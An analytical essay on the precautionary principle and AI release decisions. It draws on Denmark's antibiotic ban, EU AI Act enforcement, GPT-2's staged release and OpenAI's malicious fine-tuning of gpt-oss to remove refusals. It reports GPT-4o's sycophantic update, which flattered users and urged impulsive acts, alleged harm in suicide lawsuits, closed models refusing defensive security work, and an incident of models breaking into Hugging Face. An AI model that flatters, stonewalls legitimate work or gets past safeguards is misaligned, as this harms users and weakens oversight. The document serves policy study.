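Denmark has the best records of what followed, although they cover a broader change than the EU ban. Danish farmers gave up all antibiotic growth promoters between early 1998 and the end of 1999, partly by choice. A World Health Organization panel reviewed the results in *Impacts of antimicrobial growth promoter termination in Denmark* (2003). Farm animals received 94,200 kg of antibiotics in 2001, down 54% from the 1994 peak of 205,686 kg. Before the change, most pigs received antibiotics for most of their lives, but afterward they averaged about eight days of treatment in a life of about 170 days.

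Resistance in animals fell too. *Lower Prevalence of Antibiotic-Resistant Enterococci on U.S. Conventional Poultry Farms* cites Danish monitoring of one species of enterococcus in chickens raised for meat. The share resistant to virginiamycin fell from 66.2% in 1997 to 33.9% in 2000.

Denmark's earlier ban on avoparcin, a growth promoter related to vancomycin, dates from 1995 and so has a longer record. *Drug resistance reversal* reports that resistance to this family of drugs in Danish chickens fell from around 75% to below 5% within several years. But *Narasin used as a feed additive in conventional rearing of broilers* notes that more sensitive tests still found vancomycin-resistant bacteria in poultry 20 to 25 years after the ban. The court's phrase "virtually irreversible" therefore overstated how common resistance would remain on farms, but was about right as a warning that it might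 never disappear.

The benefit to patients is much less certain. WHO's panel found few data on healthy people and only some indication that streptogramin resistance had declined among them. *The European ban on growth-promoting antibiotics and emerging consequences* (2003), a critical review, concluded that the only human effect attributable to the EU bans was less resistance among healthy carriers. Meanwhile, human infections with vancomycin-resistant enterococci had increased in Europe. A precautionary ban is hard to judge by its results because, if it works, the harm it was meant to prevent does not occur.

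The ban also had side effects. More piglets needed treatment for diarrhoea after weaning, and vets prescribed more of some antibiotics that doctors also use. *Restrictions on antimicrobial use in food animal production* reports that treatment with antibiotics roughly doubled between 1996 and 2003, even as total use fell by 35%. WHO's panel found treatment in 2000 and 2001 close to its 1994 level. The two accounts may differ mainly because 1994 was a peak year. *Danish Integrated Antimicrobial Resistance Monitoring and Research Program* (Hammerum, Heuer and colleagues, 2007) reports that antibiotic use in pigs rose 27% from 2002 to 2004.

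The panel estimated the cost at about €1 per pig, just over 1% of production costs, and found no net cost for poultry. This estimate left out the cost of changes to farm buildings and routines, which may have been expensive for some producers. The antibiotics turned out to have no effect on growth in chickens and only a small one in pigs, and much of their benefit came from preventing disease. Although nobody could separate the harm from the drugs, farmers could get most of the benefit without using them. EU ministers decided in December 2002 to end all remaining use of antibiotic growth promoters from 2006.

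### Weak and strong forms of the principle

The best-known statement of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a 1992 United Nations conference on the environment. Under it, where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This is a weak form of the principle because it rules out one reason for inaction without specifying what to do, and any measure must still be cost-effective.

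The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners wrote in 1998, sets out a stronger form of the precautionary principle. It says that the proponent of an activity, rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof. The Rio version would let a government restrict an AI model on incomplete evidence of serious harm, while the Wingspread version would require the developer to show that the model was safe before releasing it.

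Requiring proof of safety would come close to a permanent ban on a general-purpose model, if Gebru and Torres are right that nobody can test such a model completely. The burden could be manageable if the developer instead had to show something more limited, such as that vetted access and classifiers keep a particular danger below a stated level.

The *Pfizer* judgment falls between the two forms. Makers of feed additives had to present a case and get permission before anyone could sell their products. But the EU needed evidence of its own to withdraw that permission, and could not rely only on Pfizer's failure to prove virginiamycin harmless.

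### When to choose by the worst outcome

Neither form explains how to choose when nobody knows the probabilities. One answer is maximin, a rule that compares the worst possible outcome of each option and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Used everywhere, the rule would be absurd. Someone who followed it would turn down almost any journey, because the worst outcome of travelling is a fatal crash. In "A Core Precautionary Principle" (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limits it to cases that meet four conditions, the first three of which he takes from John Rawls:

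1. The decision-maker has no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. The decision-maker cares little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options have outcomes that the decision-maker cannot accept.
4. The outcomes under consideration are realistic, which rules out far-fetched disasters.

Virginiamycin fits these conditions fairly well. The additive's benefit was small, and the scientific committee said it lacked the figures to assess the risk. Losing a last-resort treatment would be very serious, and the rat experiment showed a realistic way it could happen.

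Powerful AI models fit Gardiner's conditions less well. Nobody has reliable probabilities for the worst outcomes, so the models meet the first. The second is harder to meet, because many people would gain a lot from a model that repaired their software or sped up the search for a treatment. The relevant gain is over what people already have. If a new model is only slightly more useful than the one it replaces but much better at helping someone make a weapon, the conditions favour keeping the old one. If it can do valuable work that no available model can, the conditions no longer support maximin.

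Maximin also ignores any reduction in the probability of a disaster. In the earlier comparison of expected values, which used invented figures, a disaster cost $500 billion under both general release and tiered access, but was ten times less likely under tiered access. Maximin compares the two only in a year when the disaster happens. In that year, society is $480 billion worse off under general release, after a $20 billion benefit, and $488 billion worse off under tiered access, after a $12 billion benefit. Maximin therefore ranks general release above tiered access, which is clearly the wrong order for anyone worried about disaster. It ranks refusal first, at zero, but would rank it last if refusal could also lead to a disaster of the same size.

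### Sunstein's objection and the replies

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the principle forbids every option. It prohibits taking uncertain risks, but regulation, inaction and every course in between carry them. People think the principle is a clear guide only because they notice some risks and overlook others. For example, they tend to fear a new technology more than the harm that continues without it.

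Denmark's experience supports this. Virginiamycin might have bred resistance to human medicines, but giving up growth promoters led vets to prescribe more antibiotics that doctors also use. WHO's panel saw signs that this had increased resistance to one of those drugs, erythromycin. A rule against any action that might increase resistance would have forbidden both the additive and the ban.

Supporters of precaution can reply that Sunstein's objection applies to an extreme version of the principle. The Rio form means only that uncertainty should not block cost-effective measures, which Sunstein does not dispute. Gardiner's form avoids the objection because it applies only under certain conditions. Sunstein also accepts a narrower principle for catastrophes, that it can make sense to guard against the worst outcome when nobody can assign probabilities.

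The philosopher Daniel Steel gives a more general reply in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He says that anyone applying the principle has to state how serious the harm must be, how good the evidence must be and what response should follow. The response must then be proportional, meaning both consistent and efficient. It is consistent if the same standard of harm and evidence does not count against it, and efficient if no less costly response is also consistent.

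Steel's test handles virginiamycin better than a simple rule against risk does. If the standard is good evidence of a threat to a last-resort medicine, the additive meets it on the Council's reading of the evidence, but the ban does not, because the drugs that vets prescribed more often were less important for treating the same infections. Someone still has to choose the standard, though, and setting it at "any increase in resistance" would bring back Sunstein's problem, since both the additive and the ban would meet it.

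### Applying precaution to an AI release

Sunstein's objection is unusually strong for a model that is good at finding software flaws, because releasing it helps attackers and delaying it leaves defenders without help. The same test results are evidence of both risks, since they show how much the model could help each side find serious flaws. A standard based on those results alone would count against both release and delay.

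A consistent precaution must reduce one risk more than it raises the other. Giving the model first to people who maintain important software could do this for a time, though it does less for a small hospital with nobody to install their fixes.

In biology, delaying a model's release mainly slows research, and some people may die if a gene therapy arrives a year late. Those deaths are harder to trace to a release decision than deaths from an attack would be, but they matter just as much. The case for restriction is still stronger here, because an engineered outbreak could spread beyond anyone's control, whereas a delayed therapy can still arrive.

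Steel's demand for efficiency means choosing the least burdensome safeguard that gives enough protection. If a classifier that refuses very few ordinary requests protects the public as well as withholding the model would, the developer should use the classifier. If experts can easily get past the classifier, vetted access may be the least burdensome option that works.

Under the *Pfizer* rules, both sides need evidence. To go beyond conjecture, a regulator would need something like a test in which the model completed a realistic attack, rather than a vague warning that it might be misused. A developer who says that delay will lead to deaths should be able to name the research being held up and explain why existing models cannot do it. The bacitracin ruling suggests that a regulator might also rely on evidence about similar models. That would save time, but it is riskier with AI than with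 antibiotics, because two models with similar general abilities can have very different safeguards.

The virginiamycin ban also came with a review date and a monitoring programme. A temporary restriction on a model could have both, along with a list of repairs or test results that would end the restriction. A review date doesn't guarantee that a restriction will be lifted. The EU called its ban interim, then extended it to every antibiotic growth promoter.

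### The acceptance step in the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose models pose a "systemic risk", which in practice means the most advanced general-purpose models. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains one way to meet those duties. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues drew up its chapter on safety and security. The Code is voluntary, and *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that a company may show in other ways that it complies with the law.

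Commitment 4 of the Code (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) is the closest thing in AI law to a rule about whether a model is fit for release. A company that signs the Code has to set criteria for acceptable systemic risk, check whether its model meets them, and use the result to decide whether to go ahead with developing the model, putting it on the market or using it. Under the Code's detailed measures, the company defines measurable risk levels, based mainly on what the model can do, and includes a safety margin. If the risk is unacceptable, the company has to reduce it before proceeding, for instance by adding safeguards or restricting access.

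Like the *Pfizer* rules, this step requires the company to assess the risk before it decides, and it sets the standard at acceptable risk rather than zero risk. It covers development and use as well as sale, so a company cannot meet the commitment just by keeping a dangerous model for its own staff.

The main difference is who sets the acceptable level of risk. In *Pfizer*, the court reserved that choice for public authorities because they are politically accountable for the result. Under the Code, the company writes its own criteria and earns the revenue if the model passes. Two companies could reach different decisions about equally dangerous models. The Commission's supervision is the main check on criteria that are too lenient.

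### The Commission's power to restrict or recall a model

Article 93 of the AI Act allows the Commission, "where necessary and appropriate", to ask a company to comply with its duties, or to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The Commission can also ask the company to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The "serious and substantiated concern" standard is close to the court's position in *Pfizer*, since it requires more than conjecture but less than proof. Article 93 does not apply that standard to recalls, but a company fighting a recall in court would have good reason to cite *Pfizer* and demand evidence.

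The Commission would normally try technical talks with companies first. European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these talks its "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where they are not enough. Those powers also include demanding access to a model for testing and fining a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the Commission can turn promises a company offers during formal talks into binding commitments. A recall would not reach copies of open weights that people had already downloaded.

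The enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff. Days earlier, news had emerged that OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post (高, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 2026). A regulator that learns of a danger this way can order a recall only after the first harm has occurred.

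The Commission has since begun to use its weaker powers. On 24 August its AI Office sent companies its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risks. On 11 September a spokesman said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases" (AFP, quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). On 2 December, Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* still described those requests as the first sign of active enforcement. By then the office had also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing of models.

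## GPT-2 and gpt-oss, two releases of model weights

A developer cannot recall model weights once it has published them, so it has to check the model beforehand. In 2019, OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in stages and watched what people did with each version. In 2025, before publishing gpt-oss, it tried to make the model as dangerous as it could and measured how dangerous it became.

### GPT-2 and the fear of mass-produced false text

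GPT-2 could write several coherent paragraphs from a short prompt. When OpenAI announced it in February 2019, the company worried that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others in emails and automate abuse on social media. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI published four versions over nine months. Larger versions wrote coherent text more reliably, so the company released the smallest first.

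| Month in 2019 | Size of the version, in parameters | Other material published |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A paper on the model |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four versions and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A first report on the model's effects on society |
| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector and an updated report |

OpenAI could not take back any of these versions, but until November it could still decide not to publish the next one.

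The harm was hard to separate from the model's usefulness, since a model that can write a plausible news story can also write a false one. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that reducing misuse to zero looked "difficult or impossible" without giving up some of the flexibility that made such models useful. OpenAI used the time to find out how convincing the text was, whether anyone could detect it, and who wanted to misuse it, rather than try to build a version that could write only true stories.

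### What the studies between stages found

Four research organisations studied GPT-2 as OpenAI's partners. OpenAI's standard agreement barred partners from passing the model on and required them to update OpenAI every four weeks. Partners also had to send OpenAI any manuscript for a safety review 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. Each agreement took a long time to negotiate, and each additional partner made a leak more likely.

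Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University tested whether people believed text written by GPT-2. They gave three versions of the model the opening of a real *New York Times* article, had each write 20 continuations, and picked the most readable three or four. People found the 355-million-parameter version's stories credible about 66% of the time and the two larger versions' stories credible about 75% of the time, close to the rate for real *Times* articles.

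Picking the best stories by hand makes a model seem more convincing than it is, and someone flooding the internet with propaganda would not have time to do it. Kreps and McCain so repeated the study using an automatic process instead. The two largest versions differed less in how convincing they were than the 355-million and 774-million-parameter versions did. Readers who noticed errors often excused them because the story seemed plausible. These results were worrying for GPT-2 as a whole, but they were reassuring about releasing the largest version, because people could already download one that was nearly as convincing.

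Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies retrained GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing and found that it produced text consistent with each ideology. Retraining also caused GROVER, a language model that can detect machine-written text, to miss most of the output. But GROVER almost never flagged human writing, so if it flagged even 1% or 2% of the posts from one network of accounts, investigators would have good reason to suspect that the network was using a language model.

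OpenAI also built detectors for text generated by GPT-2. A simple one based on word frequencies was right 88% of the time for the smallest version of the model and 74% for the largest, when guessing would have been right half the time. A stronger one, built on the language model RoBERTa, was about 95% accurate on text from the largest version.

That figure comes from a test in which half the texts were machine-written. If only 1% of 10,000 posts were machine-written, a detector that was 95% accurate on both human and machine text would catch 95 of the 100 machine-written posts but also flag 495 human ones. Solaiman and colleagues expected websites to keep using other clues too, such as how fast an account writes and how many accounts share an internet address.

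The company also monitored forums where people organise disinformation and hate campaigns. It found some discussion of misusing GPT-2, mostly by people who showed little technical understanding, and this discussion had declined by mid-May. It could not observe skilled criminal groups or governments in the same way, though it knew that several governments had experimented with the model.

### Why OpenAI published the full model

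By November, people were using the smaller versions to complete computer code, correct grammar and write poetry, and OpenAI had found little evidence that anyone planned serious misuse. A group at Brown University had built and published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, also replicated GPT-2 but decided against publishing his version after talking to other researchers. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that keeping the largest version secret would not stop a motivated group, since OpenAI had already described the method and released the smaller versions.

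The staged release of GPT-2 caused debate, as Solaiman later noted, though some researchers still recommend the approach. Critics thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger. The company's own monitoring partly supports them, since the 774-million-parameter version was public for about three months without any sign of large-scale misuse. OpenAI attributed early discussion of misuse to media attention after its announcement.

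"Defending Against Neural Fake News", the paper that introduced GROVER, raised a different objection. It found that the best detector of a model's text was the model itself, and argued that releasing large generators therefore helps defenders. OpenAI's results partly contradicted that finding, since its detectors built on RoBERTa did better than equally large ones built on GPT-2. Defenders still needed samples of a model's text to train a detector, but OpenAI could publish those without the weights, as it did in May.

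*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) gives the main defence of the delay, which is that OpenAI hoped to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. Other developers were also becoming more careful. The makers of GROVER released it in steps, and the AI company Hugging Face kept some of its models private. OpenAI was hardly the only cause of this, but it had shown that a developer could delay publication for safety reasons and still publish later.

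The delay seems reasonable given what OpenAI knew in February. Researchers had to wait nine months for the largest version, but the company learned things it could not have learned from its own tests. The weakness was that OpenAI chose who could examine the model and could stop them from publishing their findings on safety grounds. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposes that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access, so that auditors need not fear losing access after an unflattering report.

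### Testing the worst case before releasing gpt-oss

Watching for misuse between release stages works best when early misuse is small and visible. OpenAI could have learned of GPT-2's dangers from a few hundred fake reviews, which would have done little damage. If a model could help someone engineer a disease outbreak, waiting for misuse to reveal the danger could do terrible harm. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss for more safety tests, then published the weights for both sizes of the model in August 2025.

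Developers of open models had usually tested how often a model refused dangerous requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI point out that this measures only the released version of the model, which an attacker can retrain. They therefore retrained the larger gpt-oss model themselves, a method they call malicious fine-tuning.

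OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill and millions of dollars for computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without making it less capable. Then they trained it to do better in biology, with access to a web browser, and in cybersecurity, using practice problems from hacking competitions. They did not publish the retrained models.

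The team compared the results with those of three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and of o3, a closed OpenAI model. For biology, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests. OpenAI had placed o3 below the "High" level in its safety rules. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

In biology, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four internal tests and did worse on the others. In further tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average. It also scored roughly three to five points above DeepSeek's model with a web browser. It did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

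The extra training made little difference in cybersecurity. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of the simulated attacks on computer networks without hints. Most of gpt-oss's failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too early, which practice at hacking did not fix. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level competition problem to solve 75% of them. An attacker who made that many attempts on a live system would probably attract attention, but could make them in private when searching public code for flaws.

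Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological abilities available in open models but would not substantially advance them. On most of the biology tests, another open model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss as released. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

### How far the tests support the decision

The comparison with other open models probably overstates what gpt-oss added. The team did not retrain those models, so it compared the most dangerous version of its own model with milder versions of the others. But a determined attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than the team did, because the team used limited training data and basic software tools, and its practice problems included no newly discovered flaws in real software.

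Scoring near o3 in the biology tests suggests that gpt-oss was below OpenAI's High level, but it does not show that the public already had equally easy access to the same help. The public could use o3 only through OpenAI's service, which refused some requests, while the tested version refused none. Wallace and colleagues treated that version as an upper limit on what someone could get from o3 with jailbreaks.

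OpenAI had also cut some of the biology material in the training data by about half. This seems to have had little effect, because gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without that cut. Stricter filtering can do more, as O'Brien and colleagues found with their small models.

Wallace and colleagues also warn against judging releases by marginal risk alone. Suppose every developer may publish a model that scores up to four points above the best open model on a test of dangerous knowledge, and that a score 20 points above today's best would be unacceptable. Five releases that each added four points would reach that level, even though every developer followed the rule. A developer therefore needs a fixed limit as well as a comparison with what is already available. OpenAI's High level was such a limit, but OpenAI set it and could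 change it.

### What a download leaves behind

Someone who downloads the weights gets the model without the account checks, classifiers and monitoring of a hosted service, so age gates no longer work. A developer could vet the first people to download the file, but not everyone they share it with. It could publish a classifier with the model, but users would decide whether to run it. The weights retain the effects of refusal training, but OpenAI's test showed that further training can remove them.

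After releasing the weights, the developer also can no longer fix its mistakes for every user. If it finds a new jailbreak in a hosted model, it can update its classifiers that day. With open weights, it can publish a better version, but anyone can keep using the old one.

A company that hosts another developer's open model can add its own age checks and filters, which could protect a teenager who uses its app without trying to evade them. These will not stop a criminal, who can choose a different host or run the model privately. The only dependable protections against deliberate misuse are therefore the choices a developer makes before publication, such as what the model learns, how capable a version to publish and when to publish it.

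### Proposals for tiers of openness

Özcan and colleagues want developers to publish weights only when there is credible evidence that they can manage the risks, and to restrict access otherwise. Safety institutes and other experts would set the thresholds and assess the models, while governments would enforce the rules and prepare society for misuse. They point out that one company can currently publish the weights of a kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release openly. They cite Meta, which released the weights of its most advanced models without publicly assessing them against its own safety framework.

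The proposal covers only advanced models. Among the ten most downloaded text-generating models on Hugging Face in July 2025, some were about 400 times as large as others. Size is an imperfect guide to danger, but a rule strict enough for the largest models would needlessly burden the makers of the smallest.

How strict the proposal is depends on what counts as demonstrated safety. Requiring proof that nobody could misuse a model would, like the strong form of the precautionary principle, come close to a ban. A worst-case test like OpenAI's is a more reasonable requirement, but it requires specialists and a lot of computing power. A university or small company might not be able to afford one, so unless a public body ran or paid for the tests, open release could become limited to large companies.

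Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, but argue that waiting for such evidence could do great harm, since a developer might learn that a model had crossed a dangerous threshold only after publishing it. This is a good reason to test before release, but developers should still base any restriction on test results for that model. The predicted flood of GPT-2 propaganda never came, which shows how easily a developer can overestimate a danger it has not measured.

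### Mistral Large 4 and Amazon Ergo

On 6 October 2026, the French company Mistral opened a preview of its largest model, Mistral Large 4, as a hosted service and promised to publish the weights by the end of the month. In the meantime, cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities would test a version with less moderation and stronger cyber abilities. Testing a less restricted version is sensible because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the restrictions.

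But announcing the date before the tests were complete made the release harder to stop. Mistral also changed the model during the month, training it for three more weeks before releasing the weights on 29 October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work on a computer's command line, rose from 28% to 41%. Early results from outside testers therefore applied to a weaker model than the one the public received.

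Mistral reported that the final model refused 96.6% of malicious cyber requests on average. Mistral also measured refusal rates of about 94% for the Chinese model Kimi K3 and 51% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Such a rate is useful to a business that runs the model as published, but it does not show what the model would do after someone retrained it, which is the flaw that Wallace and colleagues identified.

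Mistral also argues for open weights in cybersecurity. Defenders often have to reproduce a flaw to prove it is real, and closed models may refuse to help. On one test of reproducing and repairing flaws, Mistral Large 4 scored 82%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused the task. Mistral adds that an organisation could lose access to a hosted model during an attack. These are real drawbacks of safeguards, though vetting could give defenders the same help without giving it to everyone who can download the weights.

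The stronger argument for this release is that it added little to what attackers could already download. Mistral Large 4 scored 51% on a cybersecurity index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, behind two Chinese open models at 56% and 57%. The next developer can make the same argument by citing Mistral's model.

Amazon published the weights of Ergo on 1 December 2026. The model has 1.1 trillion parameters, more than 700 times as many as the largest GPT-2. KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026) reports that the model comes with Amazon's own licence, which is fairly generous but not open source.

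In its *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, Amazon promises not to deploy a model that exceeds certain risk thresholds "without appropriate safeguards in place". Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) applied the framework to an earlier Amazon model, Nova 2.0 Lite, testing for risks that included cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. If a hosted model exceeded a threshold, Amazon could keep its promise by using monitoring and classifiers. Anyone who downloaded Ergo's weights could run the model without either, so Amazon can reliably keep the promise for an open model only if the model stays below the threshold even after hostile retraining.

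### How long a closed model can stay ahead

If open models soon match a closed one, keeping the closed one private can only delay the spread of its abilities. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models were 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task. Epoch expected the gap to shrink.

Amazon (2026) compared Ergo with other open models, the leading closed models at the time, and the previous generation of closed models (GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8). The table gives the best score in each group on four of the paper's tests.

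| Test | Open models | Previous closed models | Current closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (programming) | 77.9 | 69.2 | 75.2 |
| AI SWE (Amazon's own programming tasks) | 65.4 | 55.3 | 85.3 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 35.7 | 9.0 | 70.2 |
| Ultra Long Horizon (Amazon's own very long tasks) | 20.5 | 7.3 | 72.6 |

The best open model beat the previous generation of closed models on all four tests. It also beat the current generation on DeepSWE but was still far behind on very long tasks. A company's lead over open models therefore depends on which ability it is worried about. It may have no lead in ordinary programming but a substantial one in attacks that require many hours of independent work.

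Amazon designed two of these tests itself, and Ergo was the best open model on both. KIberblick reports that Ergo scored 38 on Artificial Analysis's general index and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47. This affects the ranking of open models more than the gap between open and closed ones.

The longer the lead, the more defenders can do. Suppose a closed model can find a large number of software flaws, and defenders with early access repair 10% of the remaining flaws each month. If an equally capable open model appears after five months, 59% of the flaws will remain (0.9^5). If it appears after 22 months, only about 10% will. Withholding the closed model for longer than the lead adds little protection, because attackers can then download the same ability and use it without a classifier to block them.

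The company has some control over its lead, since keeping its model's answers from rivals may slow them down. It can also use the lead to get the model to more defenders, which raises the rate of repair. If defenders repaired 20% of the remaining flaws each month instead of 10%, a five-month lead would leave 33% of the flaws instead of 59%.

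## GPT-4o, Character.AI and age gating

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and for more than a year it was the main model behind ChatGPT. Many people liked its warm, encouraging manner, but that manner could also become sycophancy, a tendency to tell people what they want to hear even when they are wrong or in danger. AI companies have tried to train sycophancy out of their models and have restricted what teenagers can do with them. Such age gating can only protect young people, so its value depends on how closely vulnerability follows age.

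### The update of April 2025

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the likely cause. In the later stages of training, OpenAI scores the model's answers on several measures and trains it to produce more answers like the high-scoring ones. This update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the new score and other changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had kept sycophancy in check.

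OpenAI's tests did not catch the update's sycophancy. The automated test results generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, and the safety checks that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI released the update because users liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call". User approval is a poor safety test for sycophancy because people may enjoy flattery that harms them.

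By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so the flawed version reached many of them in just a few days.

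OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to block releases over personality problems, even when it could not measure them precisely. Its published rules for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that OpenAI had released a model whose goals differed so clearly from those the company wanted.

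### GPT-4o's return and retirement

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Paying customers protested, and the company reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026). Some customers needed time to move their creative work to another model, and some preferred GPT-4o's warmth. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that month that most users can tell reality from fiction or role-play, "but a small percentage cannot" (quoted in Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone*).

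The company then made GPT-5 warmer too. Its internal tests showed no increase in flattery, as The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback* reported. Later models let users adjust warmth and enthusiasm.

OpenAI (2026) retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day. That is still 100,000 people for every 100 million users. Developers could keep building on GPT-4o through the API, so its manner remained in other companies' products.

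### Raine v. OpenAI and later lawsuits

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California court in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide that April. The Raines allege that Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to confide in it, and that GPT-4o gave him information about suicide and discouraged him from turning to his family. They say OpenAI designed the model to foster emotional dependence. OpenAI denies responsibility, saying that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he evaded its safeguards and broke OpenAI's terms of use. The company has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

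Adam died two weeks before the flattering update, so undoing it could not have been enough to remove the danger his parents describe.

In November 2025, lawyers filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California. Four concerned suicides, and three came from people who said ChatGPT had caused them delusions or other psychological harm. Six of the seven users were adults, two of them aged 48.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes thirteen further complaints filed on 13 and 14 October 2026. Eight came from state attorneys general, who accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims, particularly to parents. They cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company manipulated users to make them dependent. Florida had brought a similar suit in June. The litigation group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced private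 suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

These are allegations. A suicide usually has several causes, and a plaintiff has to show that the model's behavior was one of them. The plaintiffs also allege several faults at once, including dangerous medical advice and safeguards that are easy to get around, so the suits can't be used to establish how much of the harm came from the model's warmth.

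### What warmth costs in accuracy

Ibrahim and colleagues trained five models to be warmer, using 1,617 rewritten conversations, and found that the loss of accuracy varied from test to test.

| Test | What it measures | Increase in error rate after warmth training, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Resistance to common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| MASK Disinformation | Resistance to promoting conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
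| TriviaQA | General factual knowledge | 4.9 |

The original models had error rates between 4% and 35%, depending on the test, and warmth training raised the error rate by about 60% on average. The gap between the warmth-trained and original models widened to 11 percentage points when users stated a false belief along with the question, and to 12.1 points when they also expressed an emotion. It narrowed to 5.2 points when users expressed admiration for the model.

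The warm models also wrote shorter answers, which might have left out correct information, but a gap of 7 points remained after the researchers adjusted for length. Instructing three of the original models to be warm also tended to make them less accurate, though the effect was smaller and less consistent. A company that builds a companion app on someone else's model could therefore cause some of this problem just by asking the model for a friendlier tone.

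The experiment covers only part of what the lawsuits allege. A wrong answer to a medical exam question is very different from months of conversation with someone who is suicidal. Ibrahim and colleagues note that commercial developers may use more sophisticated training, and that real users may rarely combine a personal disclosure, an emotion and a factual question in one message.

### Whether warmth is really to blame

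Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that the extra training caused much of the decline, whatever its tone. They gathered 15,870 ChatGPT conversations that people had shared and trained three small models on different versions of them. One version kept the original answers, and another had them rewritten in a warm tone.

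Training on the original answers lowered accuracy at least as much as training on the warm ones on several tests. Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from 74% to 65% with either version. A DeepSeek model's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 82% to 55% after training on the original answers and to 59% after training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute these drops to a mismatch between the long conversations used for training and the short factual questions in the tests.

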